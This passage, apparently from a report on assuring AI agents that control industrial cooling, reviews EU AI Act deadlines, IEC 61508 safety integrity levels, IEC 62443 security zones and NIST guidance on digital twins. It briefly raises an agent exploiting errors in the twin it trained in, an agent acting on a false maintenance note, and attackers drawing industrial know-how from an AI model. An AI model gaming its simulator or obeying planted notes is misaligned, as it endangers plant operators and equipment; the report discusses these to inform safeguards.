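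Systems already in use before the deadline come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those used by public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. This spares operators from replacing working equipment, but it could discourage a supplier from making a useful safety improvement that would bring an old system under the Act. The 2026 amendment moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime and into rules for that sector, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. A chiller with built-in AI may therefore face different requirements from a separate agent that sends it setpoints.

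Suppliers that follow harmonised standards would be presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's timeline lists only one such standard, on quality management, as published by October 2026, with the rest still in development.

### What the technical standards cover

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, is most useful for the interlock. It covers a protective system from hazard analysis to retirement and sets four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, which the 34-year trial would be only just long enough to show. For a function that operates rarely, level 2 requires a probability of failure on demand between one in 100 and one in 1,000. Engineers meet these targets by using component failure data, redundancy and controlled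 development in addition to test hours.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 offers no established way to assess a neural network that chooses setpoints, and it advises against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity level 2 and above. An operator can avoid much of this difficulty by applying the standard to the interlock and fallback controller and giving the agent no safety function. The standard leaves most cybersecurity to other documents, although an intruder could disable a protective system that is very reliable in ordinary use.

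IEC 62443, a standard for industrial control system security, divides a plant into zones joined by controlled connections. It sets requirements for operators, system integrators and equipment suppliers, including access control, data integrity and recovery. Its four security levels depend partly on the attacker's skills and resources. The Booz Allen tests suggest that these are harder to judge now, because an attacker with little industrial knowledge may be able to get it from an AI model. The standard can help an operator verify that a command came from the agent, but not that the agent chose a sensible fan speed or ignored a false maintenance note.

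NIST IR 8356, by Voas and colleagues, is guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology specifically on digital twins. It has no certification scheme or pass marks. It lists five security challenges, including the concentration of measurements in one place and remote control through the twin. It also lists 14 considerations for deciding whether to trust a twin, several of which apply to the cooling loop. Equipment wears out while an unsynchronised twin stays the same, errors can spread between connected twins, and a twin built after the plant may miss details that nobody can now discover. None of the 14 covers an agent that trains in a twin and exploits the twin's errors.

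Voas and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't know which tests are most likely to show that a twin is correct. They suggest comparing several independently built twins. They also mention the option of deciding that the twin is untestable and treating it as the reference. That might be acceptable for a design drawing, but in a cooling loop it would mean trusting the twin over a thermometer that shows an overheating rack.
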